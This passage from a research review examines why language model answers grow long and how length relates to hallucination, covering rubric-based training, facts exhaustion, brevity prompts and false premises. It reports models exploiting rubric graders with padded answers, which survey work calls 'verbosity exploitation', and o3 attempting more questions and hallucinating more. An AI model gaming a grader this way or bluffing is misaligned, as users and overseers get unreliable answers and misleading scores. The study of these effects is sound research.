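The first sum rewards wanted content, and the second rewards the absence of unwanted content. The rubrics used only positive weights, so the second sum was empty. Rules against bad content appeared instead as ordinary criteria, such as a requirement that the answer contain no medically incorrect statements. The formula has no term for length, although answers were capped at 2,000 tokens.

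Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 of these criteria, from 500 questions, by whether they reward the presence or absence of something. The table's last two columns show the share of criteria that the model being trained met before and after training on medical questions with the better of two judges.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
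|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaves something out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
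| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

By a rough calculation, a false claim lowered the reward very little. There were about 26 criteria per question, so an average criterion was worth about 4% of the reward. All the criteria for factual correctness together were worth 3.6%, slightly less than one average criterion. They were also yes-or-no, so once one false statement had lost the points, further false statements didn't lower the reward any more. Even before training, the model failed these criteria more often than not, so on many questions another doubtful claim would not have reduced its reward. In the inclusion rule, $\ell$ and $c$ were both close to zero.

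The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Mahmoud and colleagues asked three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to compare the trained model with the original. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 questions, and on 304 of those the judges chose the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

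The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Completeness was the only quality that improved, and it was also what the rubrics mostly rewarded. The pattern also held, though more weakly, on HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics put more weight on avoiding bad content.

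However, the judges without rubrics weren't neutral about length. They had instructions to rate conciseness before giving an overall score, and to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions are reasonable for judging medical answers, but they partly determined the result, so the 78.4% figure doesn't estimate what patients would choose. Human raters like those in Chen and colleagues' data might well have preferred the longer answers.

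The fall in factual correctness is also hard to interpret because the scale counts errors per answer. One or two false claims earn a 5, three or four earn a 3, and five or more earn a 1. An answer that makes three times as many claims will score worse even if each claim is just as reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through eight stages of training and measured which properties of the answers rose and fell together. When answers met more of the presence criteria, they contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false barely changed (−0.01). This looks like the weak form of the hypothesis. The answers had more errors mostly because they had more claims, and there was little sign that the added claims were less reliable than the rest.

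There is some independent evidence that rubrics can miss differences in quality that a simple comparison picks up. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to assess them. The lawyers agreed with the intended order 66.9% of the time when they chose the better of two documents, and 54.2% of the time when they scored documents against expert-written rubrics. These rubrics took off points for hallucinations and irrelevant material, so penalties alone don't make a rubric good. Length is hard to separate from quality in these documents, and the lawyers may have been responding partly to length.

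### Did the rubric cause the length?

Mahmoud and colleagues call the link correlational and name the experiments that would test it, such as changing the weights or adding criteria against specific faults and then retraining. They had enough computing power for only one training run per setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance.

Within the same question, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer, a fairly strong correlation (0.53), while meeting more absence criteria had almost no correlation with length (−0.005). But length and rubric scores both rose over the eight stages of training, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other.

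A comparison between their training runs is better evidence. They used two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the more reliable GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the rubrics and training settings the same. On medical questions, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weaker judge and 2.8 times with the stronger one. On science questions, answers grew to 2.4 and 1.6 times their original length. Changing the grader therefore changed the length of the answers. This is roughly the test that the strong form requires, though nobody has yet repeated these runs.

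The weaker judge's mistakes may explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met and measured the share that all three stronger judges rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weaker training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Across all the runs, about a fifth of the mistaken credits went to text that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. When a judge gives credit for being on topic, almost any relevant sentence has a fair chance of earning some, so a model can raise its score by writing more of them.

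How far this carries over to commercial models is unclear. The main model was small, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained larger versions, with up to 32 billion parameters, only to study the weaker judge's mistakes. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists "verbosity exploitation" as one way models game rubrics, by writing long answers with little substance to look complete. It also reports that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 use rubric-like criteria in training or in preparing training data. Developers only partly document these practices, so outsiders can't tell how heavily the criteria penalize errors or unneeded content.

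Mahmoud and colleagues also did not measure how sure the model was of its answers. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, which the model included 60.4% of the time when the rubric called for one, up from 25.6%. The rubric rewarded these disclaimers equally whether or not the model was uncertain, so advice to consult a doctor can look like a hedge against being wrong but may not reflect any doubt.

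## The view that longer answers cause the errors

Graders' preference for complete answers could explain why answers are long, but it doesn't explain why the added text should be false. Another view is that something other than doubt, such as a request for 500 words or a habit from training, makes the answer long, and the extra text then introduces errors.

Verbosity compensation also predicts that long answers contain more errors, so finding this pattern in ordinary answers doesn't distinguish between the two views. The obvious test is to set the answer length instead of letting the model choose it.

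### Asking for 100 words or 500

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, ran this test on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They asked for biographies of 183 people, some famous and some obscure, and varied only the requested length, which was around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They did the same for 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus.

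A language model split each answer into claims, checked them against a Wikipedia page, and then looked up the unsupported ones on Google. Factual precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The checker agreed with human annotators on 89.31% of a sample of claims, so its error rate is larger than these declines. Its errors matter less for a comparison between lengths, unless true but obscure details are harder to confirm online, in which case the real decline would be smaller.

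A fall of four points sounds minor, but it averages the reliable opening with everything after it. If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, the precision of the added 400 words alone is

$$\frac{5 \times 90.5\% - 94.5\%}{4} = 89.5\%$$

For the other subjects, the same sum gives 96.6%. The figure doesn't depend much on the assumption. If the 500-word biography held only four times as many claims as the short one, the added text would still be 89.2% accurate. (The long biography is a fresh answer, not the short one with more text attached, so "added" is a simplification.)

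Most of the extra content was true. If 100 words contain 20 claims, the short biography has about 1 false claim and 19 true ones, and the long biography has between 9 and 10 false claims and about 90 true ones. If the error rate had stayed at its 100-word level, the long biography would have had 5.5 false claims. Slightly more than half of the additional errors therefore come from making more claims, which is the effect the weak form of the hypothesis describes. The rest come from the added claims being less reliable.

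*Lost in Stories* (2026) found a similar pattern in long fiction by newer models, where the number of contradictions grew roughly in line with length. The link was much tighter for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (a correlation of 0.973) than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.478). This means the rate per page was roughly constant, which is better than one might expect, because each new sentence has more earlier sentences to contradict.

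### Do errors breed more errors?

Zhao and colleagues tested three reasons why later text might be less reliable, including error propagation, in which an early mistake leads to others. They marked every claim in a biography as supported or unsupported and measured how well each mark predicted the ones after it. The correlation was about 0.1 for the next claim and close to zero beyond that. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with next-claim correlations of about 0.10 and 0.18. Even this small effect may partly reflect how the checker splits sentences into claims, since one false sentence can produce two false claims in a row.

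They also planted errors. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943 in the first sentence of a biography, then had GPT-4o continue from there.

| Factual precision | First sentence | Second sentence | All text after the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Altered opening | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The planted errors did almost no damage, but a wrong birthday is a mild test because little else in an actor's life depends on it. A false statement that Ford was a jazz pianist would probably have done more damage.

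The model also hadn't produced this error itself, which may matter. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested three chat models on obscure subjects and replaced the first error in each answer with something else. Later errors fell by half, whether or not the replacement was true. Perhaps a model's own mistake is often part of a larger confusion, such as mixing up two people with the same name, and any replacement interrupts it. A planted birthday wouldn't start such a confusion, so Zhao and colleagues' test could easily have missed this effect.

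In some tasks, early errors do lead to later ones. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, had models write out the partner of each letter in a DNA sequence, where A pairs with T and C with G. The researchers then edited the model's own output, corrupting correct letters or fixing wrong ones, and had it write a later letter again. Corrupting letters made the later letter less likely to be right, and fixing them made it more likely, but by a smaller amount. The accuracy of the whole output so far mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation, but the task is very different from writing a biography. A model matching letters has to track its position in the input, and corrupted output may make it lose track.

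### Is it the length of the text, or running out of facts?

A second possible reason is that a model might handle a longer text less well, since each new word depends on all the words before it. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write about a person's early life or personal life at various lengths, then write 200 words on the person's career, and scored only the career part. Its precision was 92.50% after a short account of early life and 92.26% after one of about 400 words. When the first part covered personal life, precision rose slightly with length, from 92.49% to 92.79%.

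Amit and colleagues did find that length itself lowered accuracy, even when they compared outputs with the same share of earlier errors. But 95% of the drop occurred within about 67 letters. If a similar drop occurs in biographies, Zhao and colleagues would not have seen it, because their shortest context was already about 100 words.

The researchers favour an explanation called facts exhaustion, in which a model uses its reliable knowledge first and turns to less certain details when made to write more. To test it, they had GPT-4o write 400-word answers, either entirely on one topic or with 200 words on each of two. Across a pair of prompts, both versions gave each topic the same total number of words.

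Precision was higher when answers of the same total length covered two topics instead of one. It was 88.27% for early life and career, compared with 86.02% for single-topic answers, and 85.35% for early life and personal life, compared with 82.49%. Total length therefore can't explain the difference. The size of the effect is also plausible, since halving the words per topic raised precision by two to three percentage points, and precision fell by four points in total between 100 and 500 words.

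*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, a 2025 study of models that describe images, fits this explanation. It reports that cropping a picture to about a third of its area made hallucinations appear earlier in the description, as did describing part of the picture in the prompt and asking for other details. In both cases the model had less left to describe, so it would run out sooner.

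Precision seems to start very high and then stay nearly level after an early drop, rather than decline steadily as the word "exhaustion" suggests. Applying the earlier calculation in stages gives a precision of about 89.9% for the second hundred words and 89.4% for the next three hundred. The table of planted errors shows a similar pattern, with 97% for the first sentence of the original biographies and about 91% for the rest.

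The other detail is in one of Zhao and colleagues' examples. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, which the checker marked as unsupported. The 100-word biography gave February 2010 as the start of his term. The longer answer gave a different date for the same event rather than moving on to a more obscure fact.

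### The same facts, asked alone and together

Facts exhaustion can't explain an error on a fact that the model gets right in a shorter answer. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) looked for such errors. They took 600 topics from Wikipedia, half popular and half obscure, and wrote five factual questions about each with the help of a language model. Sixteen open models answered each question on its own, then answered all five in one longer reply.

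Every model did better when the questions came one at a time, except the two smallest, which did badly either way. A model usually got the same mark on a fact in both formats (73–78% of the time), but every model was wrong both times more often than it was right both times. Most failures in the long answers were therefore on facts the model also got wrong when asked alone, and longer answers made this worse.

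Accuracy also fell with position, from 51.3% on the first fact requested to 30.1% on the fifth. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found a similar pattern in summaries of long documents, where unfaithful statements cluster towards the end even though the model is given the source. Position may not explain the whole drop from 51.3% to 30.1%, because the combined question listed the five facts in the order in which the language model had written them, and later questions may have been harder. Shuffling them would show how much of the drop is due to position.

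Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also report runs of right and wrong answers, which they call momentum. The next answer was right 57% of the time after four right answers in a row, and 24% of the time after three wrong ones. Error propagation could explain this pattern, but a mixture of easy and hard topics would also produce it. For example, it would appear if a model got each fact right 60% of the time on half the topics and 20% of the time on the other half, even if no answer affected the next.

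| What came just before | Right next time, in the study | Right next time, in this calculation |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 30% | 33% |
| A right answer | 45% | 50% |
| Four right answers | 57% | 60% |
| Three wrong answers | 24% | about 25% |

The 60% and 20% are only illustrative, but the match is close enough that the runs are not good evidence that errors spread. A run of right answers mostly shows that the model knows the topic.

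The study and the one by Zhao and colleagues measure different things, so their results may not conflict as much as they seem to. Zhao and colleagues found hardly any error propagation and no harm from a longer context.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Obaid ul Islam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the facts | the model | the question |
| What changes | the requested number of words | whether a fact is requested alone or with four others |
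| Models in the main test | GPT-4o | 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters |
| A fact left out of the answer | has no effect on the score | counts as wrong |
| What the score measures | factual precision | accuracy on the requested facts, including coverage |

The treatment of omissions probably matters most. A small model that skips the fifth question hasn't hallucinated, yet it gets the same mark as one that invents a date. GPT-4o, writing a biography, could leave out any fact it was unsure of without penalty. The two sets of results can both be right. A strong model loses precision in long answers mainly because it has to choose less familiar facts, while a small model given five things to do at once does some of them worse. Running the five-question test on a strong model, with omissions counted separately, would show whether better models also do worse when given several things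 to do at once.

### Adding to a doctor's message

Models can add words even when nobody asks for a particular length. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) asked four models to make 163 messages more empathetic while keeping their meaning. Doctors had written the messages to prostate cancer patients after surgery. The original messages averaged 66 words and contained 934 medical facts in all, while the edited sets contained between 1,194 and 1,429 facts.

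Many of the new facts had no basis in what the doctor wrote. These unsupported additions, which may still be true, made up 9.5% of the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's versions and between 21% and 25% in those by Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 14B. One was a suggestion that a more cushioned bicycle seat could help, but others were more serious. Two urologists reviewed Llama's versions and flagged 32 of the 163 for possible fabrications or inaccuracies, most often a follow-up recommendation that the doctor hadn't made.

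The additions were worst in short messages. The original supported 65% of Mistral's facts for short messages and 88% for long ones, and Llama and Qwen showed the same tendency. Gemini stayed between 90% and 95% at every length. Luo and colleagues suggest that the models treat a brief message as incomplete. Arithmetic also contributes, since if a model adds two unsupported facts to every message, 60% of its facts will be supported when the original has three facts and 86% when it has twelve.

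This result doesn't contradict the finding that longer answers are less precise, because the short originals grew most in proportion. It also shows how an instruction about tone can lead to unsupported content. When Luo and colleagues asked Gemini for "high" and then "extreme" empathy, the average ratio of edited facts to original ones rose from 1.45 to 2.24 and then 2.41, while precision fell from 0.91 to 0.80 and then 0.78. The model kept about the same share of the doctor's original facts but added more around them. Uncertainty might have played some part in this, but the experiment changed only the requested tone.

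### Does brevity make large models more accurate?

If length causes errors, asking for shorter answers should prevent some of them. Reports in 2026 that brevity makes larger models more accurate trace back to a single paper, Hakim's *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026). Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of these, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than much larger ones. Hakim then gave those 115 problems to seven models with instructions to be brief, such as solving a mathematics problem in under 50 words.

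The accuracy of the four larger models rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while their median answer shrank from 197 tokens to 78. The accuracy of the three small models fell by 3.1 points. The larger models scored 61.7% when asked for the answer alone, so some explanation helped them.

The 26-point gain is much less impressive than it sounds. Hakim selected the 115 problems because the large models did badly on them with the ordinary prompt, and then used that same prompt as the baseline. Some of the failures were presumably due to the prompt's wording, and almost any new prompt would have fixed them. Spread over all 1,485 problems, the gain is worth about 2 points. Hakim didn't test brevity on the other 1,370 problems, where a loss of 2.2 points would cancel the gain.

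For multiple-choice questions, the brief prompt also changed the format of the answer as well as its length. It asked for the letter and one sentence of explanation, whereas the ordinary prompt gave no instructions about format. The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it found no letter, so a clear format could raise the score by itself. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the gap between small and large models went from 23.5 points to 24.3 instead of narrowing. Hakim's explanation is that these questions require the model to connect several sentences of a passage, which takes words.

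Hakim acknowledges that the reduction in the gap between small and large models is an upper bound, because the large models chosen for the test were unusually prone to overelaborate. The mathematics results are more persuasive than the rest. Small models led by 13.1 points with the ordinary prompt and trailed by 7.7 with the brief one, but the test included only 13 mathematics problems, a small sample on which to base general advice about prompts.

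### Where the length comes from

The view explains errors in long answers fairly well, at least for biographies written by GPT-4o. It doesn't require the model to be unsure when it starts an answer, or a grader to reward guesses.

Facts exhaustion does little to explain why models write at length when nobody asks them to. GPT-4o wrote 500 words because Zhao and colleagues told it to. Without such an instruction, a model that had used up its reliable facts after 100 words could stop. Hakim suspects that human raters who reward thoroughness taught larger models to elaborate. If so, the raters' preferences explain the length of the answers, and facts exhaustion explains some of the resulting errors.

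Models also sometimes add unrequested text when they don't seem to have run out of knowledge. On the questions in *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the experts' reference answers average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320, and of all the models tested, only GPT-5.4-mini wrote less than the experts. Most of the extra text was headings, background law and careful steps through undisputed points. Under facts exhaustion, the extra text should contain obscure and doubtful details, but much of it was material that any lawyer would already know.

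## The view that longer answers are often better answers

A tenant may need background law to follow an answer that a lawyer could follow without it. Much of what looks like padding could be explanation of this kind. If so, models write long answers because long answers are often better, and graders are right to prefer them.

### The case for saying more

A model seldom knows who is asking or why, and a reader can lose more time to a missing sentence than to an unneeded one. Suppose a sentence takes five seconds to read, and one reader in twenty would otherwise spend two minutes looking up what it says. Including it saves an average of six seconds per reader, more than the five it takes to read, so it is worth including even though 19 readers in 20 would call it padding.

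A sentence can be worth including for far fewer readers than that if omitting it could hurt someone. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a medical system made of several linked language models. One of its checks covers requests such as translating a patient's instructions to take loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C. Patients shouldn't take loperamide when they have diarrhoea with a fever, so the system has to refuse or add a warning in the patient's language, even though a faithful translation would fully answer the request.

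The reading-time calculation depends on the reader finding the sentence they need, which gets harder as the answer gets longer. A chatbot can also ask what the user wants. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* includes prompts with so little information that the best reply is a short acknowledgement or a request for clarification.

Users can also ask for more. HealthBench Professional is a benchmark of 525 cases drawn from clinicians' real chats, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco count 115 in which the user sent a follow-up message. In one example, the user asks what the FODMAP diet is and then asks for a table of permitted foods. Leaving the table out of the first answer meant this user had to send one more message, which is a small inconvenience if most people asking about the diet don't want a table.

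### Do longer answers cover more of what matters?

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measured how much of the relevant content long answers contain, and gave some facts more weight than others. For each prompt, they retrieved documents, had a language model extract facts from them, and had a judge rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question ($r$) and for how central it was to the topic ($s$). The importance of a fact is then

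$$\text{importance} = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two ratings. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that an answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, a fact with two ratings of 5 counts four times as much as a fact with two ratings of 2.

They tested six small or older models on biographies and two sets of more varied prompts. The table shows the results for LongFact, a set covering 38 topics, with every fact weighted equally. The claim counts are approximate.

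| Model | Claims per answer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 30.3% | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 34 | 37.9% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35 | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 42.6% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39 | 34.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 44.4% | 28.6% |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that longer answers are "neither necessary nor sufficient for better factuality". GPT-4o-mini came within two points of Gemini's recall with about a third fewer claims, and its precision was ten points higher. Qwen made as many claims as GPT-4o-mini, but its recall was eight points lower. Only Gemini's very long answers showed a trade-off between precision and recall. The figures show that trade-off clearly only on LongFact, although the paper describes it as appearing across different kinds of prompt. Gemini had the best precision and recall on biographies, and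 on the third set of prompts Llama 3.1 70B beat it on both measures with fewer claims.

The percentages are weak evidence of how accurate the models were. Precision on biographies was between 6% and 14%, whereas Zhao and colleagues found about 90% for GPT-4o. Jafari and colleagues counted a claim as supported only if the retrieved passages backed it up, which penalizes broad answers because a true detail that the passages didn't mention lowered the score. Recall on biographies was also low, at 11% or less, perhaps because the instructions were to extract specific and unusual facts.

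Models did better on the few facts rated most important than on the full set. A reader who wants the main points may therefore lose little from a shorter answer, but a reader who needs the other facts can't count on a long answer to include them.

### Omitted points in medical answers

Some of the most direct support for thoroughness comes from medicine. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical model trained from Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Before this training, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.503 out of 1 on HealthBench Professional and 0.222 on HealthBench Hard, a related benchmark. It failed mostly by omitting required points, and less by including content that the rubrics penalize. Taking the best of several attempts barely helped, which suggests that the model left out much the same points each time.

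The first round of training on examples aimed at these omissions raised the scores to 0.601 and 0.332, but the developers discarded it because some answers got much worse. For the second round, they cleaned up the examples, removed boilerplate in the style of medical charts and trained for less time. The scores rose to 0.634 and 0.372, so the model could supply more of the missing points without the boilerplate.

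Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that their system's answers of under 2,000 characters scored worst, averaging 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. They attribute the low scores to missing clinical facts. But the questions differ between length groups, and refusals and failed responses are also short, so missing facts may not explain the whole gap.

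Both results come from rubrics that reward answers for including more items, so they are weaker evidence of usefulness. On HealthBench Professional, an answer with no errors but only half of the wanted items gets about half marks, so omissions will look like the main failing of almost any mostly accurate answer. Doctors' answers scored 0.437, below GPT-5.4 at 0.481 and well below Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system at 0.627. The doctors may have written worse answers, or they may have included what a colleague needed and left out the other items on the checklist.

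A later version of the system is a better test, because the questions stayed the same. Cruz and Rey-Blanco told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters by cutting filler and preambles, while keeping every drug dose, time limit and warning sign. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score given by GPT-5.4 rose from 0.617 to 0.627.

That small rise probably hides a loss in rubric points. The benchmark deducts 0.0000294 for each character beyond 2,000, so the smaller deduction alone would have raised the score by about 0.047. If the published scores include the deduction, cutting more than a third of the text lowered the rubric score by about 0.036, or roughly a twentieth of the total. Results from a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, are unclear because a table in the paper shows the score falling from 0.677 to 0.659, while a footnote gives a rise of the same amount.

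How an answer is shortened makes a large difference to its rated quality. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that encourages a model to stop sooner but checks that the answer is complete. It lowered average quality ratings from 8.42 to 8.04 out of 10, whereas cutting answers off at the same length lowered them to 6.46. Some of that larger fall must come from answers that stop in the middle of a point, which would look bad to any grader.

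### What happens when models have to be brief

A question can also contain a mistake, and correcting it takes words that a direct answer doesn't need. *Phare*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, includes questions based on satirical news stories. One question is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a French party, wins the elections. No country has such a plan, but one model answered "Italy" and invented a confidential agreement.

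In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based on a false story, with either neutral instructions or a request to be concise, such as "answer the question in a few words". The request for concision made 11 of the models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, significantly worse at resisting the false story, by up to 20%. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant change.

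Dora (2025) suggests in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that models told to be brief don't have the space to point out a false premise and explain the error. The study didn't test this explanation, and its scoring rules count against it, because a model could pass by saying only that it wasn't aware of the event, which takes hardly more space than answering "Italy".

Giskard has since added reasoning models to the benchmark. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports that these models are better at rejecting false claims that a user states openly, but no better when the false claim is an unstated assumption in a question. The update has no new results on conciseness.

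A newer study, *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tests Dora's explanation more directly. It uses 300 requests written to contain a false premise, such as a request to describe the Tesla Model S at its launch in 2008 (it launched in 2012). DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date when it was given only this request. When the request also asked for formal prose for a literature review and nothing beyond the outline, it wrote about the car's public debut in 2008.

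When only a word limit was added to the request, the share of false premises that models accepted without any sign of doubt rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points across six models. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose from 3.3% to 24.7%, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it stayed at zero. A request for brevity that gave no number added only 2.2 points. Chen, Lin and colleagues then tested different limits on four of the models, using prompts that also discouraged extra comments.

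| Word limit | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29.3% | 18.3% | 28.0% | 32.7% |
| 500 | 29.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% | 35.0% |
| 3,000 | 39.5% | 11.7% | 19.6% | 42.3% |
| None | 14.7% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 29.7% |

Gemini and DeepSeek accepted more false premises with a 3,000-word limit than with a 50-word limit, even though 3,000 words leaves plenty of room to correct a date. They accepted far fewer when the limit was removed. GPT-5.1 and Grok improved when they had more room. Perhaps a word limit of any size makes the request look like an order for finished text, in which a correction would be out of place. If so, the short length does less harm than what the limit implies about the kind of answer the user wants.

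These results are compatible with Hakim's finding that brief prompts helped large models on some selected problems. Those problems were sound questions with a single right answer. When a question has a false premise, the most useful part of the answer is something the user didn't ask for.

### When a model makes more claims

Saying more can make a model both more informative and less reliable. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, a safety testing report released with two reasoning models in 2025, says that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" than the earlier o1, so it makes more claims that are right and more that are wrong. The difference was small on SimpleQA but larger on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. OpenAI reports that on PersonQA o3 was right 59% of the time and hallucinated 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for o1.

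If these are shares of all the questions, o1 left about 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. Of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, which added 12 right answers and 17 wrong ones. o1 was right about 75% of the time when it answered, so the extra attempts were much less reliable. Someone who can check the answers might still prefer o3, while someone who has to rely on them would probably be better off with o1. But o3 answered more often, and its answers may not have been any longer, so this is better evidence of bluffing than of padding. OpenAI said the cause needed more research.

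OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) measures both the share of claims that contain a factual error and the share of responses that contain at least one. Together, these measures make it easier to distinguish a model that says more from one that is less reliable. GPT-5.5 Instant improved on GPT-5.3 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, especially those about medicine, law and finance.

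Its answers on HealthBench Professional were also longer, averaging 2,775 characters compared with 2,285, and its score rose from 33.8 to 40.7 out of 100. OpenAI acknowledges that long answers can include more valuable information but also have more chances to satisfy a rubric. After a deduction for length, the improvement was 5.5 points instead of 6.9. As far as the deduction can isolate the effect of length, most of the improvement came from something else.

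### Would this reader miss it?

A workable test for padding is whether the particular reader, knowing what a passage says, would miss it if it were cut. A patient who has never heard that loperamide can be dangerous won't notice a missing warning, but would certainly wish it had been included after learning of the danger.

Researchers could run the test by giving some people the full answer and others a shortened one. If people with the shortened answer make the same decisions, hold no more false beliefs and don't need to ask again, the removed passage was padding for them. When the model can't tell who is asking, the test should include a range of likely readers, since a sentence may be worth including if one reader in twenty needs it. Researchers must first check that the passage is true, because removing a false detail can also affect readers.

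Caveats that look much alike can get different results on the test. "Don't take this if you have a fever" can change what a patient does, but "Consult a healthcare professional", in an answer to a doctor, almost certainly can't change what the doctor does.

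## Does length follow the model's doubt or the difficulty of the question?

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and there are at least four possible reasons. A model may write more because it is unsure. A hard question may need more words and also be easier to get wrong, so that doubt and length rise together without either causing the other. Writing more may itself cause errors, as in facts exhaustion. Or training may have made all answers long, whatever the model knows.

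Three experiments could tell these apart. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it acts alone, though several could be true at once.

| Explanation | Same question, several set lengths | The prompt supplies the missing fact | Training uses a new grading rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt lengthens answers | Claims are about as reliable at any length | Answers get shorter | No change, unless length protected the score |
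| Hard questions raise both doubt and length | Claims are about as reliable at any length | More answers are right, but they stay long | No change |
| Length brings errors | Claims are less reliable in longer answers | Length stays the same | If length changes, so does the error rate |
| Training lengthens everything | Claims are about as reliable at any length | Length stays the same | Length changes on easy and hard questions alike |

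Under the strong form of the hypothesis, length protects the score, so the last experiment's penalty for wrong or needless content should shorten answers mostly where the model is unsure.

Zhao and colleagues ran the first experiment on GPT-4o and found that claims in longer answers were somewhat less reliable, so length does introduce some errors. Mahmoud and colleagues ran a version of the third experiment when they compared two judges. Most of the other evidence is correlational and fits several rows of the table equally well.

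### Length as a detector of hallucinations

*The Illusion of Progress* compares methods of detecting hallucinations on three sets of short factual questions, using two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The scores below are averages over the three sets, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. "With examples" means the prompt included five sample questions with very short answers.

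| Method | Llama, with examples | Llama, without | Mistral, with examples | Mistral, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.760 | 0.732 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.725 | 0.635 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.656 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.643 | 0.693 | 0.644 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.645 |
| Variation in length of ten answers | 0.751 | 0.675 | 0.610 | 0.530 |

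Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, and Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal states differ across those answers. Length does surprisingly well for such a crude measure and beats some of the complex methods. But it doesn't beat the best method in any column, and it does worse without the examples.

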